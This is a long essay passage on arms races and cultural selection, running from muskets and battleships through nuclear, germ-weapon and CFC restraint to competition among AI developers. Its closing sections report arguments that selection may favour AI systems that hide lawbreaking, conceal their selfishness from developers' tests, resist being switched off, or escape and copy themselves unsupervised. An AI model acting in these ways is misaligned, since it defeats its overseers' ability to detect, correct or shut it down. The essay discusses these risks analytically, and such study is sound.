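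Even an exact count of the dead would include people who would have died in wars fought without muskets. The historian Angela Ballara argues that the tribes fought over custom and old grievances, and would have done so whether or not Europeans had come. Ballara and the historian James Belich think potatoes contributed more to the killing than muskets did, because surplus food let war parties travel further. But Ballara accepts that muskets made the wars more destructive, and only that extra destruction counts as harm caused by the race for muskets. Earlier wars had often been ritualised and killed relatively few people. The anthropologist Andrew Vayda's *Maoris and Muskets* (1976) argues that Māori warfare had once helped the population adjust to pressure on its land, but became maladaptive after contact with Europeans.

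Historians also disagree about why the wars ended. By the 1830s most tribes had muskets and had rebuilt their pā to withstand them, so nobody could expect an easy victory. NZHistory's *End of the wars* adds that people were exhausted, that tribal economies could not support fighting on this scale, and that missionaries helped rivals make peace without losing face. The missionaries probably don't deserve most of the credit, since they had arrived in 1814 and warring chiefs had ignored them for years. Exhaustion and the balance of arms are harder to separate because both came at about the same time. If the balance mattered most, the arms race ended only when almost every tribe had paid for muskets and none had much of an advantage left.

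Joint restraint would probably have saved thousands of lives, but it might also have left Māori less able to resist British and colonial forces, whom they fought with muskets in 1845 and again in the 1860s. But the Musket Wars had also helped to bring the British in. The wars emptied large areas that Europeans then settled, and British unease about the gun traders contributed to the decision to colonise New Zealand in 1840.

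### Guns and captives in West Africa

Ngāpuhi used captives' labour to pay for guns, but European traders on the coast of West Africa accepted captives as payment. In 1974 the economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described the result as an arms race in which states had to "raid or be raided". A state needed muskets to defend itself safely, and to buy them it needed something to export. Europeans most wanted people to enslave. Each state that raided its neighbours for captives gave them a stronger reason to do the same.

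Competition among the sellers also removed a restraint. The Catholic Church had forbidden its members to sell guns to non-Christians, but the Protestant Dutch and English were not bound by the ban and sold them in large numbers. The Portuguese, afraid of losing trade, soon followed. According to the historians David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings, annual imports rose from about 20,000 guns in the 1680s to 200,000 in the 1780s. Joseph Inikori estimates 300,000 to 400,000 a year for the end of the century.

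Access to guns could decide which states survived. In 1701 Asante, in what is now Ghana, won its independence from Denkyira after obtaining firearms and cutting off Denkyira's supply. Asante then expanded across most of the region and stopped weapons from reaching the peoples to its north.

But a few examples cannot show that guns increased the slave trade overall. Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tested the idea with annual British figures from 1699 to 1807 for the gunpowder shipped to Africa, the goods traders exchanged for slaves, and the number of people they bought. Gunpowder shipments and slave purchases rose together, but both could have risen because trade was growing. Whatley therefore estimated the normal long-run relationship among the three series. When gunpowder shipments were above the level expected from that relationship,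 slave purchases rose the following year. When slave purchases rose, gunpowder shipments kept growing for another two or three years, completing the cycle.

British gunpowder makers expanded during Europe's wars, and when peace came they had spare capacity and could supply Africa cheaply. Whatley used changes in this spare capacity to estimate how gunpowder affected slave purchases. The estimates imply that 10 per cent more gunpowder in one year led to nearly 2 per cent more slave purchases in the next. This method assumes that peace affected purchases only through gunpowder and the other cargo in the model, but peace also made voyages safer, so the estimate may be too high.

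The main result is fairly fragile too. In Whatley's initial test, the rise in purchases after a year of plentiful gunpowder was not statistically significant. It came close to significance when he gave more weight to gunpowder in years when Britain dominated its main slaving ports. His reasoning, which is reasonable, was that raiders with British powder could sell their captives to the French. Whatley also repeated the test with 17 other kinds of goods. Wrought iron, which may have included guns, showed a significant relationship, but so did glass, one group of textiles and miscellaneous manufactures. An earlier draft, *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade* (Whatley, 2014), found the cycle in the first half of the century and a different pattern in the second.

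Many historians consider this idea too simple. John Thornton argues that African rulers wanted guns because they were building larger armies for their own reasons, and that European weapons did not provoke more war. Philip Curtin thought that many captives were by-products of political wars. An Asante king similarly said in the early nineteenth century that he never went to war to catch slaves, but naturally kept the people of a king he had defeated. David Northrup notes that in the region behind the Bight of Biafra, people used guns for hunting, self-defence and funerals.

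Whatley replies that a cycle could arise without Europeans forcing anyone, because African rulers and European traders could each have been responding to competition. Rulers who went to war for political reasons still needed guns, and could pay for them by selling captives. But yearly totals for a whole coast cannot show whether any particular ruler bought guns because a neighbour had them, which is the most important step for cultural selection.

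The case also depends on who counts as a competitor. The rulers of Asante and Dahomey, another kingdom that bought guns and sold captives, grew powerful and stayed so for more than a century, while the people they sold lost their freedom and their homes. The region's population would almost certainly have been better off if its kingdoms had all limited the trade. In 2008 the economist Nathan Nunn reported that African countries from which traders took more slaves tend to be poorer today.

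### The Anglo-German naval race

The naval race between Britain and Germany began partly because Germany imitated Britain's success. In 1890 the American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan published a history that credited sea power with much of Britain's rise. Kaiser Wilhelm II read it eagerly, and from 1898 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz persuaded the German parliament to pay for a large battle fleet. Tirpitz thought a fleet about two thirds the size of Britain's would make war too risky for the British, who would then make concessions. But battleships had served Britain well because it was an island with a worldwide empire. Germany had powerful enemies on land, and Britain could block its routes to the ocean.

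In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than any existing battleship and carried ten heavy guns when most had four. The new design made older battleships much less valuable, and Britain had more of those than anyone else, so Germany could now compete from a more equal start. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed for the ship, could reasonably reply that the United States and Japan were already planning similar ones, and Britain preferred to build the new type before they did. The *Dreadnought* also forced Germany to widen the Kiel Canal, which took until 1914.

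British naval spending rose from about £31 million in 1907 to nearly £49 million in 1913, or roughly 2 per cent of national income. In 1911 Germany's naval budget was more than half as large as its army's, a heavy burden for a country that faced its main threat on land. By August 1914 Britain had about 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers, and Germany had 17 or 18. If each had built half as many, the balance would have been the same.

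Both governments understood this and tried to reach an agreement. In 1912 the British minister Richard Haldane went to Berlin for talks. Germany would slow its building only if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war, and Britain refused because that would have left France exposed. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, twice proposed a "naval holiday" in which both countries would stop building for a year, but Germany was not interested. In 1913 Tirpitz indicated he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones, which was close to the existing balance, but the two countries never signed a treaty. Both sides knew what the race was costing, but the main obstacle was that each wanted something the other would not give.

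The Anglo-German naval race probably did not cause the First World War. The crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans, and by then Germany had shifted money from its navy to its army. The historian Niall Ferguson argued in 1998 that Britain had already won the naval race, so it could not explain the war. Paul Kennedy had argued in 1980 that the rivalry also had deep economic and political roots. But the German fleet helped push Britain towards France. After the two countries coordinated their navies in 1912 and 1913, France concentrated its fleet in the Mediterranean and relied on Britain to protect its northern coast, which made it harder for Britain to stay out of the war. The race probably had more effect on who fought than on whether there was a war.

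Germany was clearly worse off for having joined the naval race with Britain. Its fleet did not deter Britain and spent most of the war in port, and its sailors mutinied in 1918. The result for Britain was mixed, because the ships it built because of the race also enforced the wartime blockade of Germany.

### When competition strengthened the competitors

*Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), by the economic historian Philip Hoffman, treats centuries of European war as a tournament. In a simple version, two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*. Each pays a fixed cost *b* to be able to fight, then chooses how much to spend. Each ruler's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. When both spend the same amount *z*, one more unit of spending raises a ruler's expected winnings by *P*/(4*z*). Neither gains by spending more or less when this equals 1, the cost of that unit,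 so each spends *P*/4.

If the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 5, each ruler spends 30 in all for an even chance of winning, and can expect to gain 20. Dividing the prize peacefully would have given each 50. Hoffman thought peaceful division was often impossible because rulers fought for glory and for victory over enemies of the faith, which they could not divide. The rulers kept the glory, while their subjects paid the taxes and suffered most of the deaths.

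But the rulers' spending also improved their weapons. In the model, the more they spend, the more chances they have to discover something that works, and rivals then copy it. Hoffman argued that this improvement required frequent wars, heavy spending, constant use of gunpowder weapons, and few obstacles to copying. Western Europe had all four for centuries, while China, for example, often fought nomads against whom early guns were of little use. Europe's leading powers were at war for more than half the years between 1550 and 1700. The Thirty Years' War alone may have killed a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. Yet by Hoffman's figures, Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914.

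Hoffman may overstate the importance of weapons. Epidemics and local allies account for much of the European conquest of the Americas, and the political scientist J. C. Sharman argued in 2019 that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African powers before the industrial age. But if Hoffman is even partly right, a competition can be terrible for most people inside it and still make the competing states stronger than everybody else. People elsewhere then suffer much of the harm. The muskets that reached New Zealand came mostly from Birmingham, whose gunmakers had grown by supplying Europe's wars. When those wars ended, West Africa received the gunpowder that Britain no longer needed.

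### How representative are these cases?

Historians remember these competitions because they ended badly or came just before something that did. Many others have been largely forgotten. Britain and France raced to build ironclad warships around 1860 but did not go to war with each other. Brazil ordered dreadnoughts in 1907, and Argentina and Chile responded with their own. All three countries wasted money, but they did not fight one another.

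Political scientists have tried to avoid this bias by counting how many disputes led to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 in which the two sides had been in an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that Wallace had counted the world wars once for each pair of enemies. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such disputes into single events and measured arms races differently. He found that only a quarter of disputes that followed a military build-up on both sides led to war, and that about three quarters of the wars had no such build-up before them. Wallace's result therefore depended heavily on the two world wars, and even Diehl's figures cover only rivals already in a serious dispute.

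A different bias makes the record look too reassuring, because nobody could have recorded a competition that killed everyone. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each hold a race with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and only one catastrophe in ten leaves anyone to write history. About 200 civilisations would have a catastrophe, and about 20 of those would have survivors to record it. With the 800 that escaped, that makes 820 histories, of which only 20, or 2.4 per cent, include a catastrophe. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow". It hardly applies to muskets or battleships, which left plenty of witnesses, but it could matter for nuclear and biological weapons.

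The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates of risk in this way, because survival is itself evidence that the risk was low. In the example, though, that evidence is weak. A civilisation would have an 82 per cent chance of still having historians after a race with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a 99 per cent chance if the risk were 1 per cent. Someone who first thought the two levels of risk equally likely, and then learned only that historians had survived, should still think there was about a 45 per cent chance that the race was the more dangerous kind.

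## What has held dangerous technologies back, and could it work worldwide?

Governments have dismantled most of the nuclear warheads that existed in 1986, and have almost ended production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. So rivals can sometimes give up a harmful technology. But these cases are evidence against strong cultural selection for such technology only if giving it up put somebody at a disadvantage. Governments may have lost little by it, because the technology gave little advantage, a substitute existed, there were no rivals left, or cheats were easy to catch.

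### Nuclear arsenals

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of the cuts came in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and its rivalry with the United States had faded, although officials often credit recent arms control agreements. Treaties did help while the Cold War was still going on. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors check.

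The United States had also cut its stockpile from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 23,000 in 1986, although no treaty required this and the Soviet stockpile was still growing. The cut did the country no obvious harm, because extra warheads add little security once a country can retaliate. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of a country's warheads, a country with 30,000 would have 1,500 left and a country with 4,000 would have 200, which is still enough to destroy the attacker's largest cities.

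Giving up the last few hundred weapons is harder. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. It gave up its six around 1990, when Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the threat it had feared was disappearing.

Restraint has been more impressive among countries that never built the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Many of the countries that held back could count on a nuclear-armed ally. Sandberg adds in *Differential Technology Development* that governments were able to restrict access to the materials for nuclear weapons because they are hard to make, and that political pressure has done more than law to stop the weapons from spreading.

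Restraint is weakening among the nine nuclear-armed states. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that their armed forces had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The number rose for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The total including retired warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones.

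New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to its main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). By December no negotiations were under way. Trump, Putin and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. China has long refused formal talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. China has about 620 warheads and is building more, while Russia has 4,400 usable warheads and the United States has 3,700.

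Cheating is also becoming harder to detect. New START had obliged the United States and Russia to declare their deployed forces, and Kristensen and Korda report that nuclear-armed states are becoming more secretive. Rivalry does not explain all of the spending on nuclear weapons. The new American land-based missile will cost about 81 per cent more than planned, and before approving it the government dismissed alternatives that seemed workable and might have been much cheaper.

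### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stockpile, whatever other countries did. The usual explanation is that germs are slow, unpredictable and hard to aim, and that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. Nixon said privately that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

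*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for a different explanation. Secret American trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale, and defence planners feared that poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. By renouncing them, Nixon could suggest that they were not worth having. Restraint served American interests under both explanations, but on this reading the United States gave up an effective weapon that would have narrowed its lead if every country had it.

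Britain, which had also abandoned its programme, proposed the treaty that became the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text and removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. Countries began to sign the convention in April 1972. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

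The Soviet programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some were standby factories that could make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The United States and Britain learned much of this only after the director of one laboratory defected in October 1989. Over the next two years, their leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as 15 times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to end it, but talks on inspecting the military laboratories broke down in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to the US Congress in 2014.

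A practice can keep spreading after the country that developed it has given it up. Soviet scientists learned a good deal from the American germ weapons programme that Nixon had ended. Almost every line of their research after 1972 followed something already visible in that programme, and the American military had carelessly published technical details of its germ bombs.

American agencies had been feeding the Soviet Union misleading reports, and after November 1969 a double agent passed on the claim that the American programme was continuing in secret. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Soviet officials appear to have made more anthrax because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing so. Leitenberg, who co-wrote the book, later concluded from interviews that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to break the treaty. Both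 could be true, since a government that had already decided to break the treaty might make more weapons if it believed its rival was making them.

The Soviet Union seems to have gained nothing from violating the treaty for two decades. Its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, except for Alaska, and because it kept the work secret, other countries had no success to copy. American restraint lasted because it required giving up little, and because the Americans did not know how much the Soviet Union was doing. If the weapon had been decisive, a treaty without inspections would have left the side that complied unable to defend itself against the other.

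### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, to cool refrigerators and propel sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They later agreed to end almost all of it, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty.

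Countries had good reason to do so. The American government estimated in the late 1980s that the treaty would cost the United States about 21 billion dollars and bring it benefits of about 3.6 trillion. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, it would have gained about 1.4 trillion. The benefits were mostly skin cancer deaths avoided, many of them far in the future, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the estimated benefits were far larger than the cost. In terms of the earlier example of five firms, a country's private gain from carrying on, *b*, was much smaller than the harm it did to itself, *c*, so even a selfish government would stop if it could do the calculation.

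Chemical companies had different incentives, because they kept the profits from CFCs and bore hardly any of the harm. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years but supported international limits from 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, it was well placed to sell more expensive substitutes, and it feared an American law that would not apply to its European competitors. On this account, limiting CFCs cost the producers little too.

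But DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal. In a 2003 history of the negotiations, the policy scholar Edward Parson argued that governments agreed on limits before anyone knew how industry would meet them, and that the limits then prompted the research. Restraint became cheap partly because governments had committed to it, so restraint that is expensive when negotiations begin may not stay expensive.

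The treaty also barred members from trading CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Rich members paid poorer members' costs of switching away from the chemicals. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

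The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, is the best evidence that restraint can work worldwide. It removed the competitive advantage that producers, at least, would otherwise have gained by continuing to make them. However, CFCs gave no country power over another, so a government that banned them did not have to fear conquest by one that kept them.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous story of a country giving up an effective weapon comes from Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese smiths soon made large numbers of their own. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the writer Noel Perrin argued that by the end of the sixteenth century Japan was using guns on a larger scale than any European country, and that it then went back to the sword. From 1607 the first of the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed Japan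 until the 1860s, brought gunmaking under central control. Smiths needed the government's permission to fill orders, and it approved fewer and fewer. Perrin thought the warrior class loved its swords and disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a warrior from a distance. He saw this as evidence that people could also turn back from nuclear weapons.

Historians of Japan have disputed most of this. David Howell argued in 2009 that the country never gave up the gun. Farmers owned many guns and used them to protect crops from wild boar and deer. Officials issued licences for these guns. Regional lords kept guns in their armouries, and schools went on teaching gunnery. When rebels seized a castle at Shimabara in 1637, both sides used guns.

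War ended in Japan after the Tokugawa defeated their last serious rivals in 1615, and the sea protected the country from its neighbours. With nobody to fight, lords had little reason to pay for better weapons, and Japanese gunsmiths were still making much the same kind of gun two centuries later. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogun and the lords hurried to buy and build modern guns and cannon. Restraint had lasted as long as Japan had no competitors, and it left the country unable to resist them when they came.

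### When do bans work?

Sandberg reviews a wider range of bans and finds a rough pattern. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can impose and enforce the ban. They tend to fail when people have strong reasons to want the technology, can develop it cheaply in small, hidden places, and answer to different authorities. Restrictions on human cloning have held mainly because hardly anyone wants to clone people. American attempts to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s failed because code is easy to copy and carry.

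This fits the four cases fairly well. Nuclear weapons need factories that are hard to hide, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a single government controlled Japan's gunsmiths. But the pattern comes from well-known examples rather than a systematic sample, and demand is hard to judge separately from the outcome, because after a successful ban it is easy to say that nobody really wanted the technology.

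Some people doubt that any ban can last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. A ban that has held so far cannot refute this, because the technology could still arrive later. A delay may still be valuable if people use it to prepare. Sandberg recommends speeding up protective technologies and safer substitutes so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. This avoids much of the difficulty of enforcing bans, but somebody has to know in advance which technologies will prove protective.

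### Assadi's three exits

Each of these cases concerned one technology, and two of the four restraints have since broken down or begun to. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi says that continued competition could lead to an "evolutionary future", in which the world develops in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were probably worse fed and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could get more food from the same land, so they outnumbered the hunter-gatherers and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Nobody chose this for humanity, or could have organised a choice at the time. Future competition might similarly favour computer minds that care about nothing but work, or space colonists who use everything they find to make more colonists.

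Assadi sees three ways societies could escape the pressure to adopt practices that are advantageous but unwanted. A world government could forbid these practices. States could coordinate closely enough to forbid them without a world government. Or defence could become so much stronger than attack that a society could ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

If world government, strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage are the only ways humanity could escape an evolutionary future, we can estimate a minimum probability for that future. For example, someone might estimate a 70 per cent chance that no world government forms, a 60 per cent chance that strong coordination is also missing in that case, and a 70 per cent chance that defence has no strong advantage if both are missing. Multiplying these gives 29 per cent, which must then be lowered to account for the chance that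 humanity dies out first. To dismiss the possibility, a person has to be very confident that at least one of the three will happen.

The weak point is the claim that there are only three. The world arguably has none of them now, yet governments forbid many profitable things. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more tightly than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. The reply is that competition may be unusually weak now. Most people live far above subsistence, so societies can tolerate some waste, and technology changes too fast for selection to settle on what works best. Both conditions could end. This is plausible but, as Assadi admits, it is speculation about a distant future. A dangerous technology might need controlling within a decade, and competition could stay weak enough for that long to allow it.

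Defensive advantage is the least helpful way to hold back collectively dangerous technology. Remoteness once let some island hunter-gatherers live as they pleased, including those on the Andaman Islands before ships could reach them and the Moriori until they were invaded in 1835. A country with a strong defence would not be driven by fear to copy its rivals' weapons. But its defence would not stop others from building something for profit that endangers everyone, and would not protect it from a worldwide catastrophe.

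Even rational states can fail to coordinate for two main reasons. They may not know each other's strength, and they may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could split what is in dispute 60 to 40 and avoid the losses of fighting. But the second country might refuse, knowing that the larger share would strengthen the first and allow it to demand more. One proposal is for countries to deposit large sums of money when they sign a treaty and lose them if they break it.

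Better technology could help with both obstacles, but it could also help cheats. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for nuclear inspections that looked trustworthy but contained a hidden way to cheat. The winning program accepted an object with only a tiny amount of nuclear material as a genuine warhead, so a country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

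### One decision-maker or many?

Bostrom has given the fullest account of the first exit. He calls it a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a shared moral code with reliable enforcement. In a 2004 essay, he argued that only a singleton could reliably stop evolution from eliminating things people value. People would have to create one by agreement or by conquest.

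In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered inventions that would let a small group cause mass destruction cheaply. Preventing that might require governments to watch everyone all the time. He imagined people wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and he knew how unpleasant this sounds. He suggested that such surveillance might be necessary for survival under certain assumptions, but he did not propose that anyone start building it now.

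The obvious danger is tyranny. Rivalry between countries spreads dangerous weapons, but it also brings down bad governments. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that a worldwide dictatorship could last much longer than earlier ones. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

A world government would be a single point of failure even if it meant well. Suppose any government has a 5 per cent chance of adopting some disastrous policy. Under one world government, everyone has a 5 per cent chance of suffering from it. With ten independent governments whose mistakes affect only their own people, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion. Real governments copy each other's mistakes, so the actual chance would be higher. But if a mistake by any one of the ten would ruin everybody, the chance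 of ruin is 40 per cent, and the single government is much safer. The case for a single decision-maker is therefore strong only for technologies whose accidents cross borders.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people can manage shared resources without a ruler above them. Her cases include the fishers of Alanya and farmers in Switzerland and Japan who have kept common land in good condition for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that lasting systems tend to have clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and rise for repeat offenders.

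For worldwide problems such as climate change, Ostrom recommended a "polycentric" approach, in which many overlapping decision-making bodies, from cities to international organisations, can try different rules and learn from the results. They can act without waiting for a global treaty, and if one fails, the others remain. The approach also largely avoids the risk of tyranny. Assadi likewise suggests that coordination among states may be a more promising aim than world government.

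Ostrom acknowledged drawbacks to her approach. A harmful activity restricted in one place may move to another, and some people will enjoy the benefits without contributing. For pollution, this slows progress, but if 90 per cent of countries halve their emissions, the world still gets most of the benefit. If nine of ten developers hold back from a technology that any one of them could use to cause a catastrophe, the tenth may still cause one, and it now has fewer competitors. The fishers Ostrom studied could also see each other's boats every day and recover from a bad season. Her evidence therefore supports her approach best where cheating is visible and mistakes are small enough to learn from.

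### Can there be too little competition?

The economist Robin Hanson fears the opposite of what Assadi describes. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that humanity's habits and norms stayed healthy because many small cultures competed, and those with damaging customs died out or lost members. Since then, peasant cultures have merged into national ones, and national elites have merged into something close to a single world culture. Peace, health and wealth also let a culture survive its mistakes for longer. With little selection between cultures and a rapidly changing economy, norms drift. Hanson regards falling birth rates as one likely result and expects our civilisation to decline and be replaced, as earlier empires were.

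Businesses are healthier on this view because they still compete and fail. Hanson would therefore have a large group adopt a measurable goal that it holds sacred, such as the date by which a million people live in space, and pursue it through an effective system of government. He favours futarchy, which uses betting markets to choose policies.

The mechanism is coherent, since selection cannot remove harmful customs if nobody suffers for having them. But the post gives a broad sketch of history without testing it. Birth rates could be falling because of contraception, schooling or the cost of housing, none of which requires a lack of cultural competition. One reader objected that rivalry among cultures is increasing, with nationalism returning and China, the West and militant Islam in conflict. The argument also depends on how Hanson measures harm, because a culture with few children may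 shrink while the people in it live as they prefer.

Hanson's argument is still a useful warning against ending competition altogether, and it applies most strongly to a singleton. It is a weaker argument against banning one kind of technology. On his account, competition between whole societies would restore healthy norms, but such competition also spread muskets and nuclear weapons. People can keep some of this competition and forbid the rest. Assadi notes that a society may set up competition deliberately, as when firms compete for customers under laws the society has chosen. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol took one group of chemicals off the market, and companies went on competing to sell the replacements.

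A ban can be narrow if developing the technology takes a huge plant or rare materials, because inspectors can watch a few sites and leave everyone else alone. But if a small group can develop it with ordinary equipment, inspectors have to watch far more people, and enforcing a treaty on just one technology begins to require the powers that make a world government frightening.

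## Is competition among AI developers selecting for racing?

Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI models, and they need huge data centres, so a narrow speed limit is more practical for AI than for germ weapons. But no American law limits how fast these companies may train new models. Since early 2026, one leading developer has withdrawn a promise to pause, and two have held back for a few weeks anyway.

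### Selection among AI systems

The best-known evolutionary argument about AI concerns the AI systems themselves. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that they meet the basic conditions for natural selection, because companies make many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and keep or copy those that do best.

Hendrycks expected this to favour "selfish" systems, meaning ones that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. An AI agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it may earn more for its owner. A system that is hard to switch off will also tend to last longer.

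Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems meet these minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve dangerous traits if they escaped and copied themselves without supervision.

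Breeders can select only for traits they can detect, and an AI system that understood what its developers wanted might hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the objection does not explain where the selfishness came from. This reply is fair, but it is less reassuring if training sometimes produces a little selfishness by accident, because tests might then remove only the selfishness they detect. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that engineers do not fully understand their own AI systems, and compare this with plant breeding before modern genetics, when new varieties of potato sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

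Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army may want a lethal AI system. Boudry and Friederich write that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". If hasty companies outgrow careful ones, or other companies copy the hasty ones, people who choose every AI system deliberately could still end up making dangerous systems. Selection among companies is therefore a separate question from domestication, and the answer depends on the five conditions.

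### Do AI developers differ, and do they copy one another?

AI companies differ in how they plan for danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven companies in summer 2025 for their plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. On a scale where a D is worth 1 point, Anthropic scored 1.0, Google DeepMind 0.77, OpenAI 0.67, Meta 0.33 and xAI 0.23. The Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek scored 0. The grades cover strategy and safety research, and a company could do well on both and still rush its next model.

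For selection to work, the differences between companies also have to last. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. If a company's habits can change this much in a year and a half, selection has little time to sort careful companies from hasty ones.

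The best example of one AI company copying another's speed is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google had a similar chatbot but had kept it from the public, partly because it feared for its reputation. About ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced a chatbot of its own. It may have been copying a successful rival, or it may have worked out that ChatGPT threatened its search business.

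In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, Ronn describes a similar pattern in social media, where platforms added endless scrolling because it had helped a rival hold people's attention. He concludes that some arms races eventually become impossible to leave. But nearly all his examples are harmful practices that spread, so they cannot show how often rivals decline to copy such a practice.

Companies also copy caution, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he explains how this "race to the top" is supposed to work. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is success-biased imitation of a careful firm, where success means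 recruiting skilled staff.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but sees two problems. Applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. More seriously, Anthropic's effort to stay at the front encourages its rivals to develop powerful AI faster as well as more carefully. Amodei concedes part of this point. He writes that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals may therefore copy both speed and caution from the same company, and nobody has measured which they copy more.

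### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies have said that they might relax their precautions if others do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It has since announced that it will rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may not last. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its precautions might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted similar ones.

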